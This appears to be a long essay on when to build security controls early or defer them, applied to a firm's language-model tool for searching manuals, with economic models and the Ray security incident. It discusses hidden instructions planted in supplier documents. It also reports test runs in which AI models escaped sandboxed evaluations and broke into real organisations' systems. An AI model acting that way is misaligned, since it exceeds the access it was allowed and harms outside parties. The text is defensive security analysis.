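Beck takes a more cautious line elsewhere when the possible loss is severe. In his September post "Reject Change, Sometimes", Beck (2026) describes a fast-growing product that might fail completely at any step. He recommends spending on measures that reduce that chance, such as better backup and recovery, because a total loss also wipes out every future gain. According to a summary in *Essays by Kent Beck*, his post on preparing for a launch also favours giving up some speed to guard against serious errors. Beck is thinking mainly of the product's own survival, whereas a leak could ruin a customer and leave the firm in business. His argument therefore needs extending to other people's losses, but it is hard to see why it would be weaker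 there.

The best answer for people who favour waiting is to make the control a condition of the change. If the tool cannot go public until the firm has separated the manuals, a late control delays the launch instead of endangering the customer. Fowler's timetable already has the team start two months before it needs the feature, but it includes no allowance for delays, which a firm working on a security control should add.

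Waiting would work well for email, because the tool cannot send anything until a developer writes the code, and the same developer can add a list of permitted recipients that week. It would work less well for supplier documents, because someone in purchasing might copy a folder of them into the place where the tool looks for manuals without involving a developer.

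## The case for building only what is hard to add later

People who take the third position sort possible controls by how hard each would be to add later. They accept yagni as the normal rule and use this sorting to identify its exceptions, the few controls that become much harder or impossible to add over time.

### The "probably are gonna need it" test

Willison's *PAGNIs* (2021) makes two exceptions to yagni, which it calls "Probably Are Gonna Need Its". The first is for things that would be so much harder to add later that adding them now is worth the risk of wasted work. The second is for things that a developer knows from experience will be worth many times the early effort.

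Willison was responding to *YAGNI exceptions*, a list by Plant, a developer who otherwise believes in the rule. Plant includes logging because developers often learn of a problem too late to start recording what caused it. He also suggests collecting slightly more data than the software needs, unless it is personal or sensitive, because a team can delete data later, but data it never collected is "gone forever".

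Willison's clearest example is a kill-switch that makes old copies of a mobile app tell the user to upgrade. Developers cannot add the switch to copies already on people's phones. He also recommends that any interface returning a list to other programs include a field for the address of the next page, even if the list fits on one page. The field takes almost no work to add, and the team can write the code for further pages when the list grows.

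He estimates that adding any of his examples to an existing project could take a team weeks or months, but that it takes an hour or less at the start with the right tools. Both figures are one developer's estimates, and the lower one assumes that someone has done the work before.

### A security list for web applications

About a week later, Kaplan-Moss, in *Probably Are Gonna Need It*, applied the test to web application security. He first warns, "You don't want to over-invest in security engineering versus feature work early on". A product that never finds customers gains nothing from being secure. His list covers basic measures that are easy at the beginning and get harder the longer a team delays them.

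He starts with the framework, the ready-made code on which developers build a website. He recommends one at least as safe as Django, which he says protects at least partly against six of the ten most common web vulnerabilities. Attackers scan the internet for basic flaws, so an unprotected site may be compromised before its developers notice. Changing frameworks later would mean rewriting much of the site, because most of its code depends on the framework.

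An audit trail records who did what and when. A team can start one at any time, but it won't show who edited a page before it was started. Kaplan-Moss would send the records to a separate service, so that an attacker who takes over the application cannot delete them.

Admin interfaces are the pages that staff use to help customers, edit content or change settings. They gain functions as a company grows, until hundreds of people may be able to use all of them. Kaplan-Moss would give each department its own admin application and check a person's role before each function runs. A team that adds these controls later has to review every function and take some away from staff who are used to having them. Attackers look for such tools. In the 2020 Twitter hack, they targeted employees whose internal tools could be used to take over prominent accounts, according to the National Law Review.

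Session invalidation forces users to log in again, which shuts out anyone using a stolen login. It is fairly easy to write, but a team that lacks it will probably discover that during an attack. Microsoft needed something similar in June 2023, when it learned that a group linked to China was using a stolen key to forge proof of login. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, reports that the company invalidated every credential derived from the key. The intruders switched to phishing almost at once, which Microsoft took as a sign that the measure had worked.

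Kaplan-Moss asks designers of services that let users contact one another to imagine what an abusive former partner could do, and to include ways to block, mute and report people. He says these protections are nearly impossible to add later, and thinks it unethical to wait for an attack before building them. He quotes a reader's point that blocking has to be part of the platform at a fundamental level, or the team will fall back on workarounds that don't stop harassment.

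### The test applied to the manuals tool

Willison and Kaplan-Moss wrote about ordinary software in 2021. The table extends their test to language-model tools, using the example firm. Its scores are judgements rather than measurements. Read-only credentials are a login that lets the tool read the document store but not change it.

| Control | Cost now | Cost later | Use today | Could the firm recover the missing data? |
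|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of inputs, outputs and tool calls | Low, with some care over sensitive text | Low for the code, but the past stays blank | Tracing wrong answers and altered manuals | No |
| Source label stored with every indexed passage | Very low | Low while all documents are in-house, high once sources mix | Finding who wrote a doubtful passage | Partly, by tracing documents one at a time |
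| One code path for every tool call | Low while search is the only call | Rises with each new kind of call | Small: one place to log calls | No data at stake |
| Read-only credentials | Very low | Moderate, once features rely on write access | Stops bugs and injected text from changing manuals | Overwritten files only, from backups |
| Off switch | Very low | Low on the firm's own server, impossible for copies already installed elsewhere | Stopping a faulty feature quickly | No data at stake |
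| Injection detector | Moderate, plus false alarms | About the same | Very small | No data at stake |
| Public-abuse filter | Moderate | About the same | None | No data at stake |

### Records that nobody can recreate

The case for building early is strongest for logs, because an entry that the software never wrote cannot be recreated later. In the Microsoft intrusion, the US State Department noticed the attackers through a log of mailbox access, which it could see only because it had paid for a premium licence. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that an earlier start was possible, because logs were normally kept for only 30 days.

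Investigators can also use logs to answer questions that nobody had when the logs were recorded. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the AI company's models were supposed to have no internet access. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

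Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In August it found a fourth incident, from January. If it had kept transcripts for only 30 days, it would have deleted the evidence months earlier. But a log is of limited use until somebody reads it, and the January transcript had been available for about seven months before Anthropic found the incident. The manuals tool would produce far fewer records, but someone would still have to read them.

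The firm should also log both what the user typed and which passages the tool retrieved. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents, that reportedly let users get summaries of files without leaving an entry in the audit log.

The main drawback of logging is the sensitive material a log collects. Willison advises against logging anything developers should not see while fixing a problem, and suggests recording a user's identifier instead of the token that proves they are logged in. The firm could store a reference to each passage and its version instead of the text. This avoids creating a second collection of confidential manuals, but it works only if the firm keeps the manuals' old versions.

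It makes sense to add source labels now, although the decision is less clear-cut. The firm loses little by waiting while every document is in-house. But the first outside document may arrive without the developers' knowledge, and once someone adds supplier files without labels, employees would have to work out where each document came from and may never be able to trace some of them. Labels also take little work to add.

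### Checks that get harder as the software grows

The best evidence on retrofitting a single checked path comes from operating systems and other shared software, where programmers added permission checks to finished code. They aimed for *complete mediation*, which means that every sensitive operation passes through a check. *Retrofitting legacy code for authorization policy enforcement* (Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha, 2006) reports that adding these checks by hand often leaves security holes. Slides for the same work put the effort at about two years for Linux and another two for the X server, the program that manages windows on many Linux machines.

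Muthukumaran, Jaeger and Ganapathy (2012), in *Leveraging “Choice” to Automate Authorization Hook Placement*, give a longer history for the X server. Developers proposed authorization checks in 2003 and deployed them in 2007, then found that they had missed some kinds of object and added more checks. Much of the difficulty was deciding what needed a check. In the code, 9,133 places met a simple definition of a sensitive operation, far more than the number of checks programmers used.

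The manuals tool is tiny by comparison, and retrofitting it might take days. Muthukumaran and colleagues also presented a tool that cuts the number of statements a programmer must consider by about 90% or more, so even large retrofits may take less work than they did. Retrofitting would still take more work than building the control early. While search is the only function to route, the firm can create a single path by writing one function. After it has added email, ordering and calendar access in three different styles, someone has to find every call and move it, and one missed call leaves a way around the check.

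Read-only credentials get harder to introduce over time for a similar reason. If the tool has permission to change manuals, a developer will eventually write a feature that uses it, perhaps one that saves a summary beside the original. Removing the permission then breaks the feature. Read-only access is enough while the tool only searches, and starting with it means that anyone who wants write access has to ask for it.

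Whether to build an off switch now depends on who runs the software. In *Every service should have a killswitch*, Goedecke shows that the switch can be a single line that checks a setting before the feature runs. Changing the setting is usually many minutes faster than releasing new code, and can be hours faster during an incident. He thinks this is especially important for features built on language models, because their possible failures are hard to foresee. But if the software runs on the firm's own server, the firm can easily add that line later. The switch is an exception to yagni only if the firm sells copies that it cannot reach afterwards, as with Willison's mobile app.

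Goedecke also warns that code nobody runs can break without anyone noticing, and he cites a Google incident partly caused by a switch that did not work. He would not put a switch on every path through the code.

### Controls that can usually wait

If the tool assembles its prompts in one place, a developer can add a call to an injection detector there about as easily in the third year as in the first. The detector also needs no history.

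A filter for public abuse, such as insults or requests for dangerous instructions, is unnecessary until the public can reach the tool. Kaplan-Moss's warning about abusive users does not apply here, because the people who query the manuals cannot contact one another through the tool. If the firm planned a shared space where customers could comment on each other's questions, it would have to design blocking and reporting from the start.

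Large AI companies treat such filters as a layer that can be added separately. Anthropic normally adds classifiers and monitoring against misuse when it makes a model generally available. The models in its three incidents ran without them because the tests were meant to measure the models' abilities in a sealed environment. Anthropic says the missing safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. So a company can leave these controls off and add them later, but this is safe only while it is right about the tool's surroundings. In these incidents, Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither had checked carefully enough.

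### Deferred controls may never arrive

Cautious builders reply that postponed controls often never get built. Microsoft, for example, had automated the replacement of old signing keys in its business login system and intended to do the same in its consumer system. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, it still had not done so when intruders struck in 2023. It had replaced consumer keys by hand, infrequently, until 2021, when it stopped altogether after the manual process contributed to a major outage. The intruders used a 2016 key that Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021 and, with the help of another flaw, reached mailboxes at 22 organisations.

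Microsoft already faced the threat of stolen keys, so its case differs from that of the firm, whose threat is still conditional. But the case shows that intending to finish work later is not enough by itself. Microsoft had no automatic alert to tell the responsible teams how old the consumer keys were, so nothing prompted them to return to the unfinished work.

People who favour deferral would answer that a firm must write down when the deferral ends. Stannard, in *Beware the Long 'YAGNI'*, suggests adding a date, so that the claim becomes "you ain't gonna need it within the next two years". For a conditional threat, an event is usually better than a date, because suppliers' files could arrive next month. The firm could use both, reassessing the missing control when someone proposes to index outside documents and in any case after two years. This answers the objection only if whoever makes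 the change has to read the written conditions first. If the firm cannot arrange that, it should build more of the controls now.

### Lists of exceptions tend to grow

People who want to build as little as possible have the opposite worry, that every developer will declare a favourite feature an exception. The original lists partly support this worry. Plant expected to add to his, and Kaplan-Moss ended by asking readers what he had missed. Kaplan-Moss's list includes a published policy and an email address for reporting vulnerabilities, which are sensible to have early but which a company could set up in an afternoon at any time.

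Willison caught himself doing the same when he included a page for running saved, read-only queries against a database, having just released a product that provides one. He then added a note that it was not a great example, because it is not particularly hard to add later. The item failed his own test, but he noticed only because he applied the test again after writing the list. The part of his test that relies on experience is harder to enforce, since most developers can remember a time when their preferred precaution helped.

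A stricter version would require a stated reason why the control will be harder to add later. For the log, the reason is that the earlier data will not exist, and for the single path it is that the number of calls will grow. Nobody can give such a reason for the detector. "We will probably need it" would not count, because the question is whether to build what the firm will probably need.

Cheaper programming should shorten the list further. In *Writing code is cheap now*, a guide from February 2026, Willison argues that coding agents have sharply reduced the cost of producing code, though good code remains considerably more expensive. He still supports yagni and warns against code that makes future changes much harder than they should be. If an agent can find and reroute every tool call in an afternoon, there is much less reason to build the single path early. The objection in Beck's post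 to building structure before it is needed also applies most strongly to the single path. The log stays on the list because a coding agent cannot recover last year's questions and answers if the tool never saved them.

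## What economic models say about waiting

People who would build controls early and people who would wait disagree first about whether waiting saves more than it risks. Economists have studied a similar choice since the early 2000s, asking whether a firm should pay for a defence now or keep the money until it knows more. Their models support waiting more strongly than most security advice does, but only under conditions that the manuals tool may not meet.

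### The option to defer

Lawrence Gordon, an accounting professor, told a US congressional subcommittee that security spending is unusually hard to justify in advance. *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector* (Gordon, 2007) explains that the benefit of a defence is a loss that never happens, so nobody can observe it. Firms also rarely have data on the worst losses, which come from lost customers and legal liability. Gordon summarises his 2003 paper with Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn, which applies to security spending much the same option argument that Beck's post makes, and calls the approach "wait and see".

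Suppose a control costs €20,000, and there is an even chance that the firm will need it to prevent a loss of €30,000. If the firm buys the control now, it spends €20,000 to avoid an expected loss of €15,000, so it loses €5,000 on average. If it waits until it knows whether it needs the control, and buys it only then, it gains €5,000 on average. It makes this gain only if it finds out before the loss occurs.

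The option to wait is worth more when the firm is less certain. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), later work by Gordon's group found that firms have less reason to defer when they share information about attacks, because sharing reduces their uncertainty. The example firm could reduce its own uncertainty by asking the purchasing department whether it plans to add supplier documents. If the department plans to add them next month, the firm would gain little by waiting.

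How long a tool will stay in use also affects whether to wait. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) lets the rate of spending change as attacks come and go. In its numerical results, the best rate rises with the risk of attack and falls towards the end of the planning period. By the same reasoning, a firm that will replace its manuals tool next year has less reason to build controls for changes that may come later.

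Some evidence suggests that firms do wait. In *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) examined Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase, which had all suffered major breaches. They found that firms increase security spending immediately and significantly after such a breach, which they consider consistent with a wait-and-see approach. But a firm that had neglected security would do the same, so the pattern cannot show that any firm waited for a good reason.

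### The iterated weakest link

Böhme and Moore (2010) ask when a firm might rationally leave known threats unaddressed. Their model, the "iterated weakest link", is a game that a defender and an attacker play over many rounds.

1. The defender owns an asset worth $1 million, which earns 5% a round, and faces 25 possible attacks.
2. The defender estimates what each attack would cost the attacker. The cheapest should cost $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on. These estimates may be wrong, and the model's level of uncertainty sets how far the true costs can stray from them.
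3. The defender chooses which attacks to block and pays for those defences.
4. The attacker, who knows the true costs, finds the cheapest attack still open and carries it out if it pays. Each success costs the defender $25,000.
5. The defender sees which attack worked and can block it in the next round. The attacker then looks for the next weakest link.

With no uncertainty, the defender blocks the 11 cheapest attacks. The cheapest remaining attack would cost the attacker $26,000 and bring in only $25,000, so the attacks stop.

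Böhme and Moore compare a defender who can invest only once, at the start, with one who can add defences in later rounds. The return in the table is the loss avoided minus the security spending, as a percentage of that spending.

| Level of uncertainty | One-off: defences | One-off: rounds with an attack | One-off: return | Staged: early defences | Staged: rounds with an attack | Staged: return |
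|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | None | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | None | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

At level 1, the staged defender suffers more than twice as many attacks but gets a much better return. Based on the figures in the table, the one-off defender spends about $18,600 a round on security and loses $600 to attacks, while the staged defender spends about $15,400 and loses about $1,500. Waiting therefore adds roughly $900 a round in losses from attacks and saves roughly $3,200 in defences, some of which would have blocked attacks nobody was going to try.

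At level 4, the one-off defender builds nothing. The attacker needs only one gap, and a defender who cannot tell where the gaps are would have to block so many attacks that the defences would cost more than they save. In this case, defence is worth buying only if the defender can react later. The staged defender blocks seven attacks and learns about the rest from the attacks that follow.

These results do not fully support either side. At level 1, the staged defender still builds nine defences before the first attack, so the model does not support starting with no defences against a threat that is already present. With no uncertainty, staging brings no benefit because the defender already knows what to build.

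The experience of British banks fits the model. When they introduced chip cards with PINs, they correctly expected less fraud in shops and with cards lost or stolen in the UK. But criminals adapted faster than the banks had foreseen, using cloned cards at foreign cash machines and making purchases without presenting a card. Many banks then began issuing devices that check PINs for online transactions. Böhme and Moore treat this as a case of defenders fixing one weak link and learning where the next one was.

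The case for building early is stronger when defences are expensive to change. Böhme and Moore add a sunk cost, which the defender cannot recover, and find that at moderate uncertainty it increases the number of early defences in the staged case. A retrofit imposes this kind of cost. *The Days Before Zero Day* (Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson, 2016) lists four conditions under which the model makes it rational to underinvest at first: the sunk cost is small, the defender can react later, the defender is unsure which attacks are easiest, and the defender can survive a successful attack.

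Heitzenrater and colleagues also extend the model to the period before release, when developers can review the design and test the code. These checks remove some weak links and reveal others. In one hypothetical scenario, eight reviews and 24 tests reduce the number of early defences needed after release to three, compared with 11 in the original model without uncertainty. Returns rise in every scenario they try that includes such checks. This result depends partly on their assumptions that early fixes are far cheaper and that developers correct every flaw they find. It still gives the example firm a reason to trace where its tool's text comes from before deciding which controls to build.

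### A defender who learns from attacks

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) makes a stronger theoretical case for reacting. It models a system as a map of the steps an attacker could take, such as breaking into a web server and moving from there to a database. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps. Money spent on a step makes it more expensive for the attacker but never blocks it completely. The paper judges a defence by the attacker's return, which is the attacker's gains divided by the cost of the attacks.

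Barth and colleagues' learning defender starts with no defences and does not know which steps exist. After each attack, the defender moves some of the budget to the steps the attacker used, considering all past attacks to avoid overreacting to the latest one. They compare this defender with a planner who knows the whole system from the start but must choose one fixed division of the budget.

They prove that, after enough rounds, the attacker's return against the learner is at most 1+ε times the return against the best fixed plan. ε can be arbitrarily small, but a smaller ε requires more rounds. If ε is 0.1, for example, the attacker's return is at most 10% higher against the learner than against the best fixed plan. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defender has divided the budget.

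The learner can also beat a planner who knows less. If only one of ten equally exposed machines holds anything valuable, a planner who doesn't know which one must spread the budget evenly, and the attacker earns ten times the return it would earn against a fully informed planner. The learner finds the valuable machine by watching where the attacks go.

"Enough rounds" can be a very large number. Barth and colleagues prove their guarantee for any number of rounds T that satisfies

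T ≥ (9.2 × (1 + 1/ε) × W)² × ln E

where E is the number of steps on the map and W measures how hard it is to defend the steps open to an attacker at the start. With ten steps and W equal to 1, the formula requires about 780 attacks to guarantee that the attacker does at most twice as well, and about 23,500 to bring the difference down to 10%. These are worst-case figures, and a real defender might learn much faster. But no firm would want to learn how to protect its manuals from even a few dozen successful attacks.

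The result depends on two main conditions. First, the defender must be able to survive any single attack, so that it can use what it learned in the next round. Barth and colleagues have in mind intrusions like the theft of credit card numbers, which harm a business but don't destroy it. Second, the defender must be able to move its budget freely, for instance by reassigning staff from firewall rules to database permissions.

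The manuals tool only partly meets these conditions. If it leaked a customer's machine designs, the firm would probably survive, but the customer might go out of business. The firm can reassign a developer in a day, but redesigning a tool in which every feature trusts every passage takes much longer. The model also assumes that the defender can see past attacks, and Barth and colleagues advise firms to invest in monitoring. A hidden instruction that makes the tool favour one supplier's parts might go unnoticed for years, which is another reason to start the log early.

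### Waiting for a change without waiting for an attack

In both models, the defender waits for an attack and learns from the damage. A firm that defers a control for a conditional threat waits instead for a change in its tool's scope, and usually makes that change itself. It can therefore learn from its project plan, before any attack, that supplier documents, for example, are about to enter the corpus.

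A conditional threat cannot reach the tool until the change that exposes it, so until then the firm suffers none of the extra attacks that Böhme and Moore's staged defender accepts. If the firm finishes the control before the change goes live, it avoids the early spending without accepting those attacks. Both sides tend to miss this difference, and early builders sometimes talk as if deferring a control meant leaving it out until someone is harmed.

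People who favour waiting cannot cite the models' returns as support, because the staged defender does well by learning from attacks which defences matter. While the example firm waits, it learns about the files, the connection and the model it will use, but nothing about what a hostile supplier would try. When it makes the change, it will be in the same position as a defender in the first round. Böhme and Moore's results imply that, at moderate uncertainty, it should then put most of its defences in place before exposing the tool and keep some money back for surprises.

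Waiting for a change differs from waiting for an attack only if someone notices the change. If someone in purchasing adds supplier files without telling the developers, the firm will be waiting for an attack without knowing or choosing it. It will also have fewer defences than the staged defender would have built, and its staff may not recognise an attack. The firm is therefore choosing between building controls now and relying on someone to notice the change in time.

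### Losses that fall on other people

People who favor building controls early object that a firm which counts only its own losses will wait too long, and the models can lead to the same mistake. Böhme and Moore say that their model ignores the public costs of insecurity, and that governments may need to correct for them. The senior executives whom Gordon and colleagues interviewed gave little if any consideration to losses outside the firm.

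*Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* reports that Gordon and colleagues extended an earlier investment model to include harm to outsiders. They found that the best level of spending for society exceeds the best level for the firm by at most 37% of the outsiders' expected loss. If customers' expected loss were €100,000, the firm should spend at most €37,000 more than it would if it counted only its own losses.

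*Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) simulates how low security spending by some firms affects others. The model starts with 5,000 defenders, 50 ransomware groups and 200 insurers, and uses published data to set ransom sizes and recovery costs. In each round, each defender invests in security, buys insurance or does nothing, whichever minimises its own expected loss.

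When the defenders are free to choose how much to spend on security, they lose everything in all 100 runs. Most spend nothing early on, so the attackers rob the weak ones and use the money to attack the strong. Requiring every defender to spend at least 1% of its resources on security each round doesn't save them, because they eventually use up their wealth, mostly on security. With a 2% minimum, defences become strong within about ten rounds, before the attackers have grown rich. Attacks soon stop, and the defenders keep a sizeable share of their wealth while spending less on security overall than under the 1% rule.

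The simulation has serious limits, most of which Hastings and Sethumadhavan point out themselves. In the main version, wealth changes hands but never grows. When they let the defenders' wealth grow by 1% or more a round, the growth outpaces the ransoms even though security falls to nothing. They draw no strong conclusions from that version because the results are so sensitive to the growth rate. They also treat security as a single quantity that money buys, so the model includes no difference between useful and useless controls.

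Even if the 2% result is right, it gives little support to building controls for conditional threats. The weak defenders harm others because attackers can already reach them. A hostile supplier gains nothing from a tool it cannot attack, even if the tool lacks controls. The argument for a minimum standard therefore applies once the tool becomes exposed, and it is a good reason to require that the control be ready by then.

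### A break-even for supplier documents

A rough calculation can show what the decision depends on. Suppose the firm is deciding whether to build a control against hidden instructions in supplier documents. The figures below are invented, and the unit is a person-day, one day's work by one developer.

- There is a 30% chance that supplier documents will enter the corpus, and if they do, it will happen in a year.
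- The control takes 10 days to build now, or 15 days later.
- If the firm builds it now, it costs half a day a month to carry until then.
- If the documents arrive, there is a 40% chance that the early control doesn't suit them and needs 8 days of repair.
- An attack through an unprotected corpus would cost the firm the equivalent of 200 days.

Building now takes 10 days, and carrying the control through the year takes another 6. The expected repair adds 0.3 × 0.4 × 8, or 0.96 days, for a total of 16.96. This total includes everything Fowler lists against building early except delay, which would increase it.

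Waiting loses 0.3 × (15 + *m* × 200) days, where *m* is the chance that the change goes unnoticed and causes the loss. If *m* is 0.5, waiting loses 34.5 days, about twice as many as building now takes. If *m* is 0.05, it loses 7.5 days, less than half as many as building now takes. The two choices are equal when *m* is about 0.21.

The next table changes the size of the loss and the likelihood of the change, leaving the other figures alone.

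| Chance of the change | Loss in days | Build now | Wait, *m* = 0.05 | Wait, *m* = 0.5 | Break-even *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 | 16.96 | 5.25 | 12 | 0.83 |
| 30% | 200 | 16.96 | 7.5 | 34.5 | 0.21 |
| 30% | 1,000 | 16.96 | 19.5 | 154.5 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 200 | 17.92 | 15 | 69 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 200 | 19.2 | 25 | 115 | 0.02 |

A larger loss or a more likely change lowers the value of *m* at which building now becomes the better choice. With a loss of 1,000 days, waiting is better only if *m* is below about 4%. If someone is certain to notice the change, so that *m* is zero, waiting takes fewer days in every row. Even in the last row, where the firm is sure to need the control, waiting takes 15 days and building now takes 19.2. Beck's post claimed that waiting could be the better choice even when the forecast was right, and in this example it is, as long as the firm never misses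 the change.

The loss should include what other people would lose. Suppose *m* is 0.15. If the firm counts only its own loss of 200 days, waiting comes to 13.5 days and building now to 16.96, so the firm would wait. If a customer would also lose 200 days, the figure for waiting rises to 22.5 days, and the firm should build now.

The chance *m* multiplies the chance that nobody notices the change by the chance that an unnoticed change leads to an attack that causes the loss. If half of unnoticed changes would end in the loss, the break-even of 0.21 corresponds to about a 42% chance of missing the change. If fewer than about one in five would, waiting is cheaper even if nobody ever notices. A firm that trusts its suppliers might argue that its risk is that low, but the chance of an attack grows the longer the tool stays exposed.

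The calculation favours early building in one respect, because it assumes the early control works once the developers have repaired it. If the control could fail unnoticed, the loss counted against building now would have to include part of the 200-day loss.

The conclusion would change if the retrofit took much more work. In the example, adding the control late takes only one and a half times as much work as building it now. With *m* at zero, the late control would have to take more than 56 days, over five times as long as building it now, before building now became the better choice. Heitzenrater and colleagues cite a survey of software projects in which correcting an error in operation cost 100 to 1,000 times as much as correcting it when setting the requirements. If adding a missing control were anything like that, the firm should build now whatever the value of *m*. But the survey covered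 errors in software, and leaving out a control that the tool does not yet need is not an error. Programmers spent years adding permission checks to Linux and the X server, which is more relevant evidence that some retrofits take a great deal of work. For a control that is about as easy to add later as now, the answer depends mainly on *m*.

The firm can also reduce *m*, for instance by making the tool refuse documents from unapproved sources. Reducing *m* from 0.5 to 0.05 would lower the expected cost of waiting by 27 days. If this check took less than about 9.5 days to build and run, waiting with it in place would have a lower expected cost than building the full control now. The check might also catch other changes to the corpus, in which case the firm could divide those days among several conditional threats.

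## Whether anyone notices when the scope changes

The break-even calculation used invented figures and depended heavily on the chance of missing a change in the tool's scope. Real cases show how people miss such changes. The best documented involves Ray, the framework that some users exposed to the internet.

### Ray and the controlled network

Ray is open-source software that AI developers use to train and run models across a group of machines, called a cluster, when a model is too large for one machine. Ray is designed to run whatever code people send it, and for years anyone who could reach a cluster's control page over the network could send code without logging in.

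Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, left out authentication on the condition, stated on Ray's *Security* page, that "security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster". According to the page, whoever provides the machines is responsible for keeping them on a controlled network, and developers are responsible for running only code they trust. The example firm would be doing much the same if it left out a control and wrote down that the manuals must stay in-house.

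In late 2023, outside researchers reported five flaws in Ray, and Anyscale fixed four. The fifth, Ray's missing authentication, became CVE-2023-48022 in the public catalogue of known security flaws, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Anyscale disputed the entry. According to the US government's record of the flaw, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the company argued that its documentation says Ray is not for use "outside of a strictly controlled network environment". The "disputed" label means the catalogue's managers take no side.

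By then, attackers had probably already found clusters outside any such network. Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks, reported in March 2024 that intruders were using other people's clusters to mine cryptocurrency and had gained access to passwords, database logins and AI models. The earliest sign of an attack was from 5 September 2023, twelve weeks before the entry appeared.

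### Why Anyscale left authentication out

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that the missing login is not a bug. Anyone inside the cluster's boundary is meant to be able to run code, so the missing login gives them nothing extra, and users are responsible for keeping strangers out. The company had considered adding authentication but feared that users would rely on it too much and neglect the security of the surrounding network. For the same reason, people who favour waiting worry that early detectors would give false assurance.

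The argument has some merit, since a login can leak. Anyscale also conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised authentication in a later release. TechRadar's *Ray framework flaw exploited for hackers to breach servers* quotes Anyscale calling the omission "a long-standing design decision". But Oligo Security reports that Anyscale also regarded authentication as unfinished work that was complex to add and might break existing uses. If so, Anyscale was defending a principle, but it also faced the practical difficulty of adding authentication to an existing product.

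In TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*, an Anyscale spokesperson responded to the reported attacks by saying that, to the company's knowledge, none of its customers had reported related malicious activity. That is weak evidence that the attacks were rare. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024) explains that the clusters the company hosts for customers have authentication switched on. The people at risk were running the free version themselves, and many may never have had contact with the company.

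### Why a written condition was not enough

Ray's documentation stated the condition plainly, but many users either never read that page or followed other instructions that led them to break the condition. Industry experts who spoke to Oligo Security did not know that the control page accepted jobs. Oligo also found that Ray's official guide to one common type of installation encouraged users to make the control page reachable from any network, as did many ready-made configuration files. A user who copied one of these could break the condition unintentionally.

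Security teams might still have caught the problem with scanners, programs that check a firm's software against lists of known flaws. But many scanners skip disputed entries, and Oligo found that Google's open-source vulnerability database did not include this one in March 2024. A team could scan an exposed cluster and not find the flaw. The database now has an entry for it, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), marked as disputed.

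Many of these users probably put Ray on an open network on the first day, so the condition was false from the start and there was no later change in scope to notice. Anyscale's developers also could not see how these users had set up their networks.

The example firm should do better, because its developers and its purchasing department can talk to each other. But a buyer who adds a supplier's folder to the manuals is much like a Ray user who copies a sample configuration. The tool works, no warning appears, and the buyer has no reason to suspect that the folder's contents are a security matter.

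### How many clusters were exposed

Oligo's first report described thousands of compromised servers, but the company told TechTarget that it had observed about 500 exposed network addresses, which might belong to hundreds of organisations. The figures may differ partly because Oligo counted machines for one and clusters for the other.

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) later reported in *ShadowRay 2.0* that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand. Elsewhere they say "over 200,000" and note that some are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. A caption describes the growth as tenfold, which would put the earlier figure nearer 20,000. They confirmed only a portion of the exposed servers as vulnerable or compromised.

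Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo, and little independent evidence confirms the scale. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* (2024), a record in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, relies on Oligo's report. Still, even the lowest count shows that a written condition can go unmet at hundreds of organisations.

The counts don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many clusters stayed on closed networks. TechTarget mentions about five million downloads of one packaged version of Ray by November 2023, but one user can download it many times, and some downloads never become a running cluster.

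### Authentication arrives, first as an option

Ray 2.52.0, released in November 2025, added token authentication, which requires anyone contacting the cluster to present a shared secret. Saglam (2025) wrote for Anyscale, in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, that relying on the network had been sufficient in trusted environments but "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments". The feature arrived two years after the company promised it, and users still had to switch it on.

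A security firm, VulnCheck, promptly filed a new entry, this time against the insecure default. The catalogue's managers withdrew it within a week. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, they did so because the entry conflicted with the older one and because the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model. So a documented condition can keep a weakness out of the lists many firms use to find weaknesses.

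In August 2026, CISA added a different Ray flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that a malicious web page could reach a copy of Ray running on the visitor's own laptop. A developer could have followed the documentation by keeping Ray off the internet and still been at risk, because the laptop's browser was also inside the boundary and loaded pages written by strangers. Saglam warns that every machine and service inside the boundary is, in effect, authorised to submit work.

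Version 2.52.0 fixed that flaw, and tokens provide a further defence against similar attacks. Under the rollout in Ray's guide to token authentication, tokens are on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61. Anyscale has now done most of what early builders would have asked for at the start, although its documentation still describes tokens as an addition to a controlled network.

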